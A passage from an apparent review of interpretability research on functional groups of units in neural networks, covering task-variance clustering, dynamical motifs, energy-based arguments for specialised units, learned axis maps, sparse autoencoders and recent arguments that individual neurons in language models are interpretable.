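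This is useful for finding out which tasks a unit serves, because direction doesn't matter to that question, just as rotation didn't matter for the curve detectors. But finding out whether the network uses different units for some directions would require clustering the responses directly.

Task variance also loses two other kinds of information. A unit that responds only to the rule, or only to the passage of time, has the same activity for every stimulus. Its task variance is therefore zero, and it drops out of the analysis even if the network can't do the task without it. Because the measure averages over the whole trial, a unit that varies while the stimulus is present can also have the same score as one that varies only during the response.

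### Activation functions and the order of training

To test how general the clusters were, the New York team trained 256 networks, one for every combination of four activation functions (the nonlinear functions that turn a unit's total input into its activity), two architectures, two ways of setting the initial weights, four strengths of a penalty on weights, and four strengths of a penalty on activity.

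| Activation function | Can be negative | Levels off at high input | Typical number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, log(1 + eˣ) | No | No | More than five in over 80% of networks with Softplus or ReLU |
| ReLU, max(*x*, 0) | No | No | As for Softplus |
| Tanh | Yes | Yes | Two in about 80% of networks with Tanh or ReTanh |
| ReTanh, max(tanh *x*, 0) | No | Yes | As for Tanh |

The activation function mattered far more than any other setting. However, two was the smallest number of clusters the search allowed, so a result of two may mean that a network had no clusters. The only networks with Tanh or ReTanh that learned all 20 tasks used gated units, which have extra components that control how quickly their activity changes. Some of the apparent effect of the activation function could therefore come from the architecture, although plain and gated networks with Softplus or ReLU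 differed much less.

The team concluded that clusters tend to form when activity doesn't level off, but could not say why.

The order of training also affects the groups. The original networks were trained on all 20 tasks in random order, whereas animals usually learn tasks one after another. The team therefore trained other networks on easier versions of a few tasks in sequence, with a penalty for changing weights that were important for earlier tasks. In these networks, the two groups that each served only one of the context-dependent decision tasks nearly disappeared, and most units took part in both tasks.

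Recordings from the frontal cortex of monkeys doing similar tasks also showed mostly mixed neurons. This matches the networks trained in sequence, but the measurements were so noisy that the team had to reduce the 36 stimulus conditions to four. The same two tasks can evidently produce separate or mixed units depending on how the network learned them, so clusters found in one network may not appear in another that performs just as well.

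### From clusters to dynamical motifs

The lesions had shown that some clusters matter for particular tasks, but not what the clusters do. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) studied this using 15 of the tasks with simpler inputs. They divided each task into periods, such as the first stimulus, the memory delay and the response, and calculated each unit's variance in each period. They then used hierarchical clustering to group both the units and the periods.

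This revealed groups that averaging over a whole task would hide. For example, the units active during responses included one cluster for tasks in which the network must react to a stimulus immediately and another for tasks in which it responds from memory.

To explain the clusters, Driscoll and colleagues looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same while the input is constant. A fixed point is stable if the network returns to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if the network moves away. They use the term "dynamical motif" for an arrangement of fixed points that performs a particular computation.

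One motif is a ring attractor, a closed loop of fixed points. Activity near the ring moves onto it but doesn't drift along it, so the position on the ring can store a direction. In a task where the network has to remember a direction and then respond, the ring works as follows:

1. The rule input puts the network in a starting state at the centre of the ring.
2. The stimulus pushes the activity outwards, in a direction that depends on the stimulus.
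3. When the stimulus disappears, the activity settles on the nearest part of the ring and stays there.
4. During the delay, the ring lies in directions of activity that the output weights ignore, so the network doesn't respond too soon. When the fixation signal ends, the ring tilts into directions that those weights read, and the network responds.

The Anti version of the task uses the same ring, but the rule input changes the second step so that the activity ends up on the opposite side of the ring. Tasks that only require the network to remember one of two categories use a different motif, with two stable points instead of a ring.

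Driscoll and colleagues checked whether two tasks share a motif by changing the input for one task into the input for the other in steps of 5% and tracking the fixed points. If the points moved smoothly without changing from stable to unstable, they counted the motif as shared. A sudden change is weaker evidence that the motifs differ, because another path between the two inputs might have been smooth. Even much larger networks without noise shared motifs, so sharing wasn't just a result of having too few units.

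They then silenced clusters in a network with 128 units:

| Function of the silenced units | Tasks affected |
|---|---|
| Delayed response | Tasks that require a delayed response |
| Anti stimulus | Anti tasks |
| Modality 1 | Tasks that rely on modality 1 |
| Modality 2 | Tasks that rely on modality 2 |
| Memory for categories | Category tasks |
| Memory for directions | Tasks that require remembering a direction |

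Silencing the delayed-response cluster largely stopped the ring from tilting into the directions that the output weights read out, but barely changed the fixed points during the stimulus period of the same tasks. The lesion thus removed a particular step, which a drop in accuracy alone could not show.

These six lesions are examples and cover only eight of the 26 clusters. The two memory lesions each combined two neighbouring clusters, because the cut-off separating them was partly arbitrary. The results are good evidence for the functions of the lesioned clusters, but they don't establish that the network has exactly 26 groups.

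In another experiment, Driscoll and colleagues tested whether networks could reuse their motifs. They trained networks on two tasks, one requiring an opposite response and the other requiring memory of a direction. They then froze all the weights and trained only a new rule input for a task that combined the two requirements. These networks learned the combined task about as quickly as networks that had practised all the other tasks. Networks that had never practised an opposite response learned the combined task slowly or not at all.

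Driscoll and colleagues also offer an explanation for the activation function's effect. Motifs that would interfere with each other need to occupy separate directions of activity. When units can't be negative and training penalises activity, aligning those directions with individual units minimises the penalty. Tanh networks don't have this reason to align them. Similarities between their task periods followed much the same pattern as in the other networks, which Driscoll and colleagues take as a sign that the groups are still there but spread across mixtures of units. Strictly, this is evidence of groups of task periods, not of units. In 2026, other researchers retrained networks on these tasks to look for groups along rotated axes.

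This explanation doesn't fit all the New York results, because most ReTanh networks had only two clusters even though ReTanh can't be negative either. Driscoll and colleagues found that networks with non-negative functions, a group that includes ReTanh, did have sparse profiles, with most units varying in only a few periods. They penalised activity in all their networks and measured sparsity instead of counting clusters, so the two results aren't directly comparable. It's unclear whether clusters depend on activity that can't be negative, activity that doesn't level off, or both.

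### Tasks that need more than one population

A network can contain groups that its task doesn't require. In 2022, a team at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris tested which tasks require groups by using shuffling to remove the group structure and checking whether the network still worked.

They trained networks with a restricted, "low-rank" pattern of connections. In the simplest case, the weight from unit *j* to unit *i* is *m*ᵢ*n*ⱼ/*N*, where *N* is the number of units. Each unit is then fully described by its *m* and *n*, its weights from the inputs, and its weight to the output. For a context-dependent decision task, that makes seven numbers per unit, so a network of 512 units can be represented as 512 points in seven dimensions. These numbers describe the units' connections rather than their responses.

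The test fits a single Gaussian to the cloud, draws new units from it at random, and assembles them into a new network. This network has the same overall statistics as the original but no separate groups. If it can still do the task, the task doesn't require groups. If it can't, the researchers repeat the test with a mixture of two Gaussians.

| Task | Populations needed |
|---|---|
| Decide the direction of one noisy signal | One |
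| Compare two stimuli separated by a delay | One |
| Combine evidence from two signals | One |
| Use one of two signals, depending on a context cue | At least two |
| Decide whether two stimuli separated by a delay match | At least two |

Comparing two stimuli across a delay requires more complex dynamics than deciding about a single signal, but not more populations. Connections of higher rank are sufficient because they let the population represent more quantities at once. Higher rank wasn't enough for the context-dependent decision. Single-population networks still performed poorly on it, even after the researchers adjusted the fitted Gaussian through further training.

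The test is stronger than ePAIRS because it checks whether the task requires more than one cloud of profiles, while ePAIRS checks only whether the profiles look like a single cloud. But it gives only the minimum number of groups, and a particular network may have more. One network solved the context-dependent task with three working populations and a fourth that took no part. For the matching task, the researchers also adjusted the fitted distributions through further training, so the original network's statistics alone may not have been enough to rebuild a working network.

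Two populations help because the context cue can change their gains separately. A unit's gain is the slope of its activation function at its current input, or how much its activity changes when its input changes slightly. With tanh, the gain is 1 when the input is 0 and about 0.07 when the input is 2. A constant input from a context cue can therefore make a unit almost unresponsive to other signals.

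Suppose one population passes on signal A, another passes on signal B, and both have a gain of 1. If the cue for context A raises the second population's input to 2, the weight of signal A stays at 1 and that of signal B falls to 0.07. The cue for context B does the reverse. In a single random population, the cue would reduce the effect of both signals by the same factor, so the network couldn't select one over the other.

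In the matching task, the first stimulus can act as the cue. It changes the gain of one population, which changes how the network's internal variables affect each other.

The team also found that context-selective units are not always useful. They gave stronger context cues to a network whose task is to combine two signals regardless of context. Some units then responded differently in different contexts, much like those in the context-dependent task. But silencing the units most selective for context did about as much damage as silencing random units. The same kind of selectivity did matter in the context-dependent task.

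### Why single units might specialise

The Paris results explain why some tasks need groups, but not why a single unit should represent just one thing. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) propose an answer based on the facts that real neurons can't have negative firing rates and that firing uses energy. They use this to explain why brains have functional cell types, such as cells that represent location and cells that represent nearby objects.

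Their basic model is a layer with activities *z* = *Me* + *b*. The list *e* contains independent factors, such as an animal's position and the position of an object. Each factor has mean 0 and variance σ², and ranges from −*a* to *a*. *M*ⱼₖ is the weight of factor *k* in unit *j*, and *b*ⱼ is the unit's baseline activity. The energy cost is the average of the sum of the squared activities. No activity may be negative, and the variances of the units' activities must sum to a constant *C*, since otherwise the layer could save energy by setting every activity to 0. The derivation has four steps.

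1. The average of a squared quantity is its variance plus its squared average. The energy is therefore *C* + Σⱼ *b*ⱼ².
2. The baseline has to be high enough to keep the unit's lowest activity at zero. Because the factors are independent, they can all take their worst values at once, so the lowest possible baseline is *b*ⱼ = *a* Σₖ |*M*ⱼₖ|.
3. Squaring this gives *a*² Σₖ *M*ⱼₖ² plus *a*² times the sum of |*M*ⱼₖ||*M*ⱼₗ| over all pairs of different factors *k* and *l*. Added up over the units, the first part is *a*²*C*/σ², which is fixed.
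4. The total energy is therefore (1 + *a*²/σ²)*C* + *a*² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |*M*ⱼₖ||*M*ⱼₗ|.

Only the last term depends on how the factors are mixed. It is zero when each unit has a non-zero weight for at most one factor, so the total is lowest for those arrangements.

For example, two units could represent two factors, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, as 0.8*e*₁ − 0.6*e*₂ and 0.6*e*₁ + 0.8*e*₂. Each unit would then need a baseline of 1.4 to keep its activity from going negative. If each unit instead represents one factor, the baselines are 1. The total variance is 0.67 in both cases, but the total mean squared activity is 4.59 for the mixed units and 2.67 for the separate ones. If activity could be negative, neither arrangement would need a baseline, and both would have the same mean squared activity.

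A second theorem covers a layer that receives only mixtures of the factors and has to reconstruct its input. The published proof contained an error. In a corrected version, Whittington and colleagues add the assumption that each unit's activity is a linear function of the factors, and they give a counterexample to the theorem without it. The counterexample uses four units with activities max(*u*, 0), max(−*u*, 0), max(*v*, 0) and max(−*v*, 0), where *u* = (*e*₁ + *e*₂)/√2 and *v* = (*e*₁ − *e*₂)/√2. Every unit mixes both factors, but together the four reconstruct the input perfectly with half the energy of the best linear arrangement.

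Splitting each signal into a positive and a negative half removes the need for a baseline, which was the reason to avoid mixing. Four units that split *e*₁ and *e*₂ this way would use exactly as much energy as the mixed units, so they have no energy advantage. Since ReLU units compute exactly this kind of half, the theorem alone can't explain why networks with ReLU or Softplus form clusters.

The evidence for nonlinear networks comes from simulations. Whittington and colleagues trained deep ReLU networks on nonlinear mixtures of independent factors and found that the factors stayed mixed in early layers but were separated in later ones. In simple linear networks, units separated the factors only if training included every constraint.

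Whittington and colleagues also trained a model to predict locations, objects and actions in a simulated space. When the objects moved between environments, two kinds of unit appeared. One resembled grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations, and the other resembled object-vector cells, which fire at a particular distance and direction from an object. Without ReLU, only one mixed kind appeared. When the objects always stayed in the same places, the grid patterns shifted towards them. Whittington and colleagues call the two kinds doubly dissociated, meaning that the units' responses differ in two ways, not that removing each kind harms a different ability.

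The requirement that the factors be independent turns out to be stricter than necessary. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, proved an exact condition for a linear layer that has to reconstruct its factors. What matters most is whether the factors can take their extreme values together. In the simplest case, where two factors are uncorrelated and average zero, one mixed unit is cheaper than two separate units if

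*b*² < *b*₁² + *b*₂²,

where *b* is the baseline that the mixed unit needs and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are those of the separate units. If both factors range from −1 to 1 and can reach −1 together, a unit that adds them needs a baseline of 2. Since 4 is more than 1 + 1, separate units are cheaper. If the lowest values never occur together and the sum never falls below −1.2, the squared baseline is 1.44, and mixing is cheaper.

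A single data point can therefore change the best arrangement. When Dorrell and colleagues removed one extreme point from a data set, the optimal units changed from separate to mixed. They also trained a nonlinear network to report which region of an image contained a lit pixel and where in that region it was. Removing combinations of extreme values of these two factors made the units much more mixed. Correlations that left all the extreme combinations in place had less effect, even when the factors were equally dependent by a standard statistical measure.

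Whether a layer contains specialised units can therefore depend on rare combinations in its training data. For the same reason, the theory may not apply to the 20-task network. Stimulus variables from different tasks never vary at the same time. If two such variables each range from −1 to 1 and are 0 during the other's task, their sum never falls below −1, so the inequality favours mixing them in one unit. Yet the trained networks often used separate units for such tasks. One likely reason is that their rule inputs can silence a whole group of units during tasks that don't use it, as happens in the context-dependent decisions, whereas a linear unit with a fixed baseline can't be silenced this way.

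## Clustering directions instead of units

Suppose one unit carries a signal *a* that varies only during task A, and another carries a signal *b* that varies only during task B, each with a variance of 1. Their fractional task variances are +1 and −1, so any sensible algorithm will put them in different clusters. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two units that carry (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2.

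| Unit's activation | Variance in task A | Variance in task B | Fractional task variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| *b* | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (*a* + *b*)/√2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (*a* − *b*)/√2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The rotated units have identical profiles, so clustering groups them together, and zeroing either one disturbs both tasks. But the rotation loses no information, because a later layer could still recover *a* and *b* from the sum and difference of the two activations.

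Clusters of units depend on the basis, the set of axes used to describe a layer's activity. A layer whose units don't cluster may still have separate functional groups along other directions. Driscoll and colleagues suspected that this was true of tanh networks, in which the New York team had found few clusters of units.

### Learning a better set of axes

Saha and colleagues tested the idea by searching for axes that separate two functions. They transform a layer's activity *h* into *z* = *Qh*, where *Q* is a square matrix, and divide the coordinates of *z* into three blocks. One block is for function A, one is for function B, and a residual block holds everything else. They compare three kinds of matrix:

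- A permutation only reorders the units, so each block is a set of ordinary units.
- An orthogonal matrix rotates the axes but keeps them at right angles.
- An invertible matrix can also stretch and shear the space, so the new axes can meet at any angle. A limit on the condition number, the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest, keeps the distortion in check.

Sometimes a rotation can't fully separate two quantities. Suppose two units represent *a* along the direction (1, 0) and *b* along (0.6, 0.8), so their activations are *a* + 0.6*b* and 0.8*b*. A rotation can produce one axis whose coordinate depends only on *a*, but the coordinate along the perpendicular axis is then 0.6*a* + *b*. Setting the first coordinate to zero leaves some of *a* in the second. An invertible map can use *a* and *b* as the coordinates, so setting one to zero doesn't change the other.

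For recurrent networks, the team trains *Q* together with simple linear readouts, so that block A alone is enough to produce the right answers in task A, and block B alone is enough in task B. They then run the network on 500 new trials per task, ablating one block at every time step.

The double dissociation index summarises the damage:

DDI = min(*d*_A, *d*_B) − max(*c*_A, *c*_B), or zero if this is negative.

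Here *d*_A is the drop in accuracy on task A when the team removes block A, and *c*_A is the drop on task A when they remove block B. Likewise, *d*_B is the drop on task B when they remove block B, and *c*_B is the drop on task B when they remove block A. The index is high only for a clear double dissociation.

One experiment used ten tanh networks that receive noisy motion and colour inputs at once and must report one or the other, depending on a cue. The table gives their average accuracy with an invertible map.

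| Removed block | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion | 51% | 84% |
| Colour | 85% | 56% |
| Residual | 72% | 72% |

The smaller of the two intended drops is 31 percentage points and the larger side effect is 4, so the index is about 0.28. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on this task, so the index could hardly exceed 0.37. This makes 0.28 a strong dissociation, even though Saha and colleagues describe 1 as a perfect score. Sets of units and rotated axes both scored close to zero at every block size the team tested, from 2 to 50 dimensions.

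### Groups that the tanh units concealed

In their main experiment, Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 units on 11 of the New York team's tasks and compared the Anti task with a simple decision between two stimuli. Fractional task variance was above 0.5 or below −0.5 for 74% of the units in the softplus network and 30% in the tanh network.

| Axes | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
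| Units, ranked by fractional task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh network had some apparently specialised units, but removing them did too much damage to the other task. Searching for a better choice of units raised the index only to 0.08. Rotating the axes revealed two groups of directions, and ablation confirmed that each group mattered mainly for its own task. So the network's computation was clustered, but along directions that did not line up with individual units.

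The pattern in the scores is more reliable than their exact values. Every rotation is an invertible map, so the best invertible map must score at least as well as the best rotation. It scored lower for softplus, which shows that the search doesn't always find the best axes. The 0.47 for tanh is the highest score from all the block sizes and distortion limits the team tried. During training, they also kept whichever version of the map had the largest selective effects by a rough estimate, so they partly selected for the result they later measured, although they measured it on new trials.

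Two other pairs of tasks didn't separate under any setting. One paired the simple decision with a delayed version, and the other paired it with a version that adds a second signal to ignore. The index never rose above 0.052 for either pair in either network. The harder task in each pair includes the easier one, so a method that measures something real should not separate them.

### Style, content, syntax and meaning

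The same team applied the three kinds of map to image and language models. These models have no pair of tasks to score, so the researchers trained *Q* on examples that share one property and differ in another. They redrew 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings, then trained the content block to respond similarly to the same photograph in different styles, and the style block to respond similarly to different photographs in the same style.

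The test set combined each of 100 new photographs with each of 100 new styles, so every image shared its content with 99 others and its style with another 99. For each image, the team found the 99 nearest neighbours in the style block and counted how many had the same style. They repeated the count in the content block, then divided the style block's count by the content block's. A ratio of 1 means the style block is no better than the content block at matching styles. A second ratio compares the blocks on matching content. The results below are for the last layer before the output of Swin-Base, an image classifier.

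| Axes | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Orthogonal | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Invertible | 16.1 | 5.3 |

No division of the units separated style from content. An invertible map separated them well, though far from completely. For the single nearest neighbour, the style block still matched content about 69% as often as the content block did. Several other families of image model gave similar results, but the ResNets' ratios stayed below 1.3 even with invertible maps.

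For language models, the team trained the maps on 3,900 pairs of paraphrases, and on sentences that a language model wrote with the same grammatical structure but different words. To score each block, they took its success rate at retrieving its own kind of match, subtracted the other block's success rate at the same task, and divided the difference by the first rate.

| Axes | GPT-2 XL, syntax | GPT-2 XL, meaning | Pythia 410M, syntax | Pythia 410M, meaning |
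|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Orthogonal | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Invertible | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

Saha and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases often share words, which makes them easier to match by meaning. The same may be true of matching by syntax, since their examples of sentences with one structure all contain "through", "their" and "when". A block that detects a few such words could do well without representing grammar in general.

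The paper's abstract describes these as dissociations "under subspace ablation", but the image and language experiments measure only retrieval. Nobody removed the content block and checked whether the model could still recognise objects, though the discussion lists this test as a next step. Retrieval shows that researchers can read style and content from different directions, but it doesn't show whether the model uses those directions separately.

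For comparison, the team used regression on the motion and colour networks to find the single direction that best predicted the motion signal, and another for colour. Each direction accounted for about three quarters of the variance in its signal. Yet removing either one lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, because the networks relied on a larger set of directions.

### Could the maps invent the groups?

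An invertible map of hundreds of dimensions is flexible enough that it might separate any two things a researcher chose. Saha and colleagues ran several controls to test this.

In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps averaged 0.26 on the double dissociation index. Random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts in different directions, 100 for each learned map, averaged 0.0009. Maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.01. In Swin-Base, shuffling the labels for style and content reduced the scores to about chance.

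As another control, the team tried to separate an image's content from its digit category, using handwritten digits in 100 styles. This is impossible because the content of an image of a 7 includes the fact that it is a 7, so no block can hold all of the content and none of the category. The category score was negative, ranging from −0.08 for the single nearest neighbour to −0.84 for the ten nearest. The same procedure did separate content from style.

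These controls make it unlikely that the maps create a split from nothing. But a researcher can only use a map to look for a split they already have in mind. In the imaginary set of 60 face units, someone who supplied pictures labelled "face" and "object" would get a face block and an object block, but wouldn't learn that half of the units prefer left profiles. The method can confirm a suspected pair of groups, including one that clustering the units would miss, but it can't discover groups that nobody suspected. The team has not yet extended it to more than two functions at a time.

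### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Many researchers use sparse autoencoders to find directions without first specifying which functions to look for. The usual argument for these autoencoders is based on superposition, the hypothesis that a layer can represent more features than it has units by giving the features directions that are only roughly at right angles to each other.

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. Suppose the five directions are 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is active, with a strength of 1, then reading the activity along each direction gives 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. A later layer that ignores anything below 0.5 correctly detects only feature 1. But if features 1 and 3 are both active with a strength of 1, the activity points exactly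 along the direction of feature 2. The reading is 0.62 along that direction and 0.19 along each of the two correct ones, so the later layer detects only feature 2. The arrangement works only if the features are sparse, meaning few are active at once.

*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that both superposition and rotation make units respond to mixtures. A suitable rotation can completely undo the 45-degree example, but superposition needs a different remedy. No invertible map can give each of five features its own axis in a plane, because a plane has only two axes.

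A sparse autoencoder gets around this by using more features than the layer has units. It multiplies the layer's activity *x* by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function that sets most of the results to zero, which gives a long list of feature activations *f*ᵢ. It then rebuilds the activity as *x̂* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, where *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and *b* is a constant. In a common version, training minimises

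‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises activity in the features. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used this method to turn a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features. These included features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater who didn't know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret.

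### Clustering the features

Thousands of features present the same problem as a layer of thousands of units, and researchers have clustered the features in two main ways.

Features can be clustered by the angle between their directions. In 2024, a team based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this for features from the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, using cosine similarity. For each cluster, they rebuilt the layer's activity from that cluster's features alone and plotted the result along its main dimensions. In one cluster, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, and in another, the months did.

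The aggregate label for this group would be "weekday features". Inside it, the team found a ring with no natural place to divide it. Clustering by angle could easily have split the ring. If seven directions are spread evenly around a flat circle, the cosine similarity is 0.62 for adjacent days but −0.90 for days three apart. If all seven also share an equally large component that means "some weekday", the similarities rise to 0.81 and 0.05. Whether an algorithm keeps the week together therefore depends on the size of the shared component, and on whether the algorithm requires every pair to be similar or only each feature and its neighbours.

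The same team then tested whether models use such circles. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. When they replaced only the activity in the plane of the circle with the activity for another day, the answers changed accordingly. They had found these planes from the models' activity on the questions, so the experiment supports the idea that models calculate with circles but does not directly test the clusters of features.

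The other way to group features is by co-occurrence, or how often they are active in the same piece of text. Another study from the same group in 2024 divided documents into blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which features of a small Gemma 2 model were active in each. One measure it used is the phi coefficient:

φ = (*n*₁₁*n*₀₀ − *n*₁₀*n*₀₁) / √(*n*₁ *n*₀ *m*₁ *m*₀)

Here *n*₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features are active, *n*₀₀ the number in which neither is, *n*₁₀ the number in which only the first is, and *n*₀₁ the number in which only the second is. The first feature is active in *n*₁ blocks and inactive in *n*₀, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the same counts for the second. Suppose each feature is active in 100 of 1,000 blocks. Then φ is 0.78 if they share 80 blocks and 0 if they share 10, the number expected by chance.

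Features for mathematics and computer code formed one large cluster, which the researchers compared to a lobe of the brain. Features in the same cluster also pointed in similar directions far more often than they would if the directions were random. The two ways of clustering therefore partly agree, at least for large groups. However, the study didn't ablate the lobes, and features that appear in the same documents may only share a subject, so a "code" lobe could contain features with different functions.

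Shilov and colleagues apply a relative of this method to neurons, linking those that repeatedly contribute to the same predictions.

### Feature splitting

Work in 2025 and 2026 has cast doubt on whether these features are the natural parts of a network. One problem is feature splitting, in which one feature becomes several as the dictionary (the full set of features) grows. For example, a single feature for days of the week might split into seven, one for each day.

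When features split, the size of a cluster may reflect the size of the dictionary, so seven weekday features aren't evidence that the model devotes seven parts to weekdays. Splitting also makes the choice of similarity measure matter more. The features for Monday and Tuesday are rarely active on the same token, so a measure of co-occurrence on single tokens would separate them. But they may well both be active within a block of 256 tokens, and the angle between them is probably small, so other measures could group them. Clustering could also help to counter splitting, because if the parts of a split feature stay close together, their cluster may be more stable than any one of them.

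*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists splitting among several flaws of learned features. Another is absorption, where a general feature doesn't respond to inputs that a more specific feature covers. For example, a feature for words that begin with S might not respond to a particular S word that has its own feature. The general feature's profile is then missing those responses, which can affect its cluster. The features also only approximate the layer, and whatever they leave out has no label.

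Different teams have found different features in the same model, according to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. A feature that seemed to mean "God" could turn out to respond to any vaguely religious text, and sometimes to text with no obvious connection to religion.

Researchers found a more basic problem when they trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. The standard summary scores, including how well another model could describe the features, often failed to distinguish these features from those of trained models. This may be because text itself contains a mixture of many sparse features, which even a random network passes on. Some features of trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but features or clusters that look sensible are not enough to show this. Random networks are therefore a useful control here,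 as they were for Lange and colleagues' clusters of units.

### The case for neurons

Several studies in 2026 argue that units are not too mixed to separate if researchers look at the right ones, so these flaws may be avoidable.

Each layer of a language model contains a block called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. In Llama 3.1 8B, this block calculates 14,336 activations, applying a nonlinear function to each one separately, and then mixes them into 4,096 outputs. Each activation belongs to a unit that researchers usually call a neuron. Because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, rotating the activations would change what the block computes, so training may align features with individual neurons. Researchers therefore say that the neurons form a privileged basis. No such function acts on each output separately, so features are less likely to align with individual outputs.

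Arora and colleagues measured how much this matters with incomplete sentences such as "The parents", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked the neurons by their effect on that preference, kept the top ones, and fixed all the others at their average activations. They then calculated

faithfulness = (*m*_circuit − *m*_none) / (*m*_full − *m*_none),

where *m* is how strongly the model prefers the correct verb when it has only the chosen neurons, none of them, or all of them. If the three values are 4.5, 0 and 5, faithfulness is 0.9. They also did the reverse, removing the chosen neurons and checking that the preference disappeared.

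Earlier comparisons between neurons and sparse autoencoders used MLP outputs. Using MLP activations instead reduced the number of neurons needed by a factor of about 100. A better method of ranking neurons closed most of the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders, and about 200 neurons were then enough for near-perfect scores on both tests. By this measure, neurons were as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and using them required no second network to train and introduced no reconstruction error.

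This is strong evidence about which neurons matter for subject-verb agreement, but it doesn't show that each of the 200 neurons has a single, understandable function. The sentences also follow only four simple templates. Most of the experiments compared neurons with just one family of sparse autoencoders, although tests on Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

It also partly explains why Saha and colleagues found so little separation among units in language models. They mostly analysed the model's activity near its output, averaged over all the tokens of a sentence. In a standard language model, that activity is a running total to which every MLP adds its outputs, so there is little reason to expect its coordinates to match functions. The failure of permutations there is therefore only weak evidence about the neurons inside the MLPs. This doesn't explain the result for the tanh networks,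 whose nonlinear function does act on each unit separately. Their units still didn't separate the tasks, so a privileged basis makes it possible for features to align with units but doesn't guarantee it.

### Does a neuron have one job?

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire make a broader case in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that uses only some of its neurons for each token. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on every pass through the model, its loss rose by only 2.9%.

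This bears on the earlier objection that a neuron's medium-strength activations can stand for different concepts from its strong ones. If weak activations have little effect, a description of the strong ones may be enough for most purposes. But a small rise in average loss could hide serious damage to a rare ability.

Tigges and colleagues then looked for different functions within each neuron. They traced which earlier components had driven the neuron's strong activations and which later ones its output had affected, and clustered the results into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. The method resembles Bağcı and colleagues' way of splitting a unit by its inputs, but also considers downstream effects.

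The team also tested written descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. But the comparison was with random text, so a description that captured only the general topic could score well. A harder test removed the neuron and replaced it with activations simulated from its description. In the range of strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that the method could have repaired.

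Neurons can look much more consistent when judged by their effects instead of their inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that is active for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases. A profile of its inputs alone would suggest two unrelated functions. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

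*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

Cammarata, who was first author on the curve-detector study, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. A well-known InceptionV1 neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which looked like an arbitrary combination. Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines, since it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. Other neurons seem to acquire new triggers by association. One neuron in a language model detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

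Neurons in models like Qwen3-32B can take positive or negative values, and each half of a neuron's range is called a "pole". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Anyone clustering these neurons may therefore need to treat each neuron's two poles as separate units.

The 90% figure is preliminary, and Cammarata calls the whole essay a working hypothesis. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started judged only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it studied a different model, GPT-2 XL, with weaker tools and a different standard. *I Can See Everything* therefore warns against treating the difference between the two figures as a direct measure of improvement. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a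 random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons. This is a fairer comparison because the model is the same, though the standard may still differ.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. "Pointed things" can cover cats and cars, and with enough ingenuity someone could find a phrase to cover almost any set of triggers. A description is more convincing if it predicts new triggers, as this one did with flames, and if it also predicts what the neuron won't respond to. Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that a neuron might do something quite different in combination with others, which no description of single neurons can rule out.

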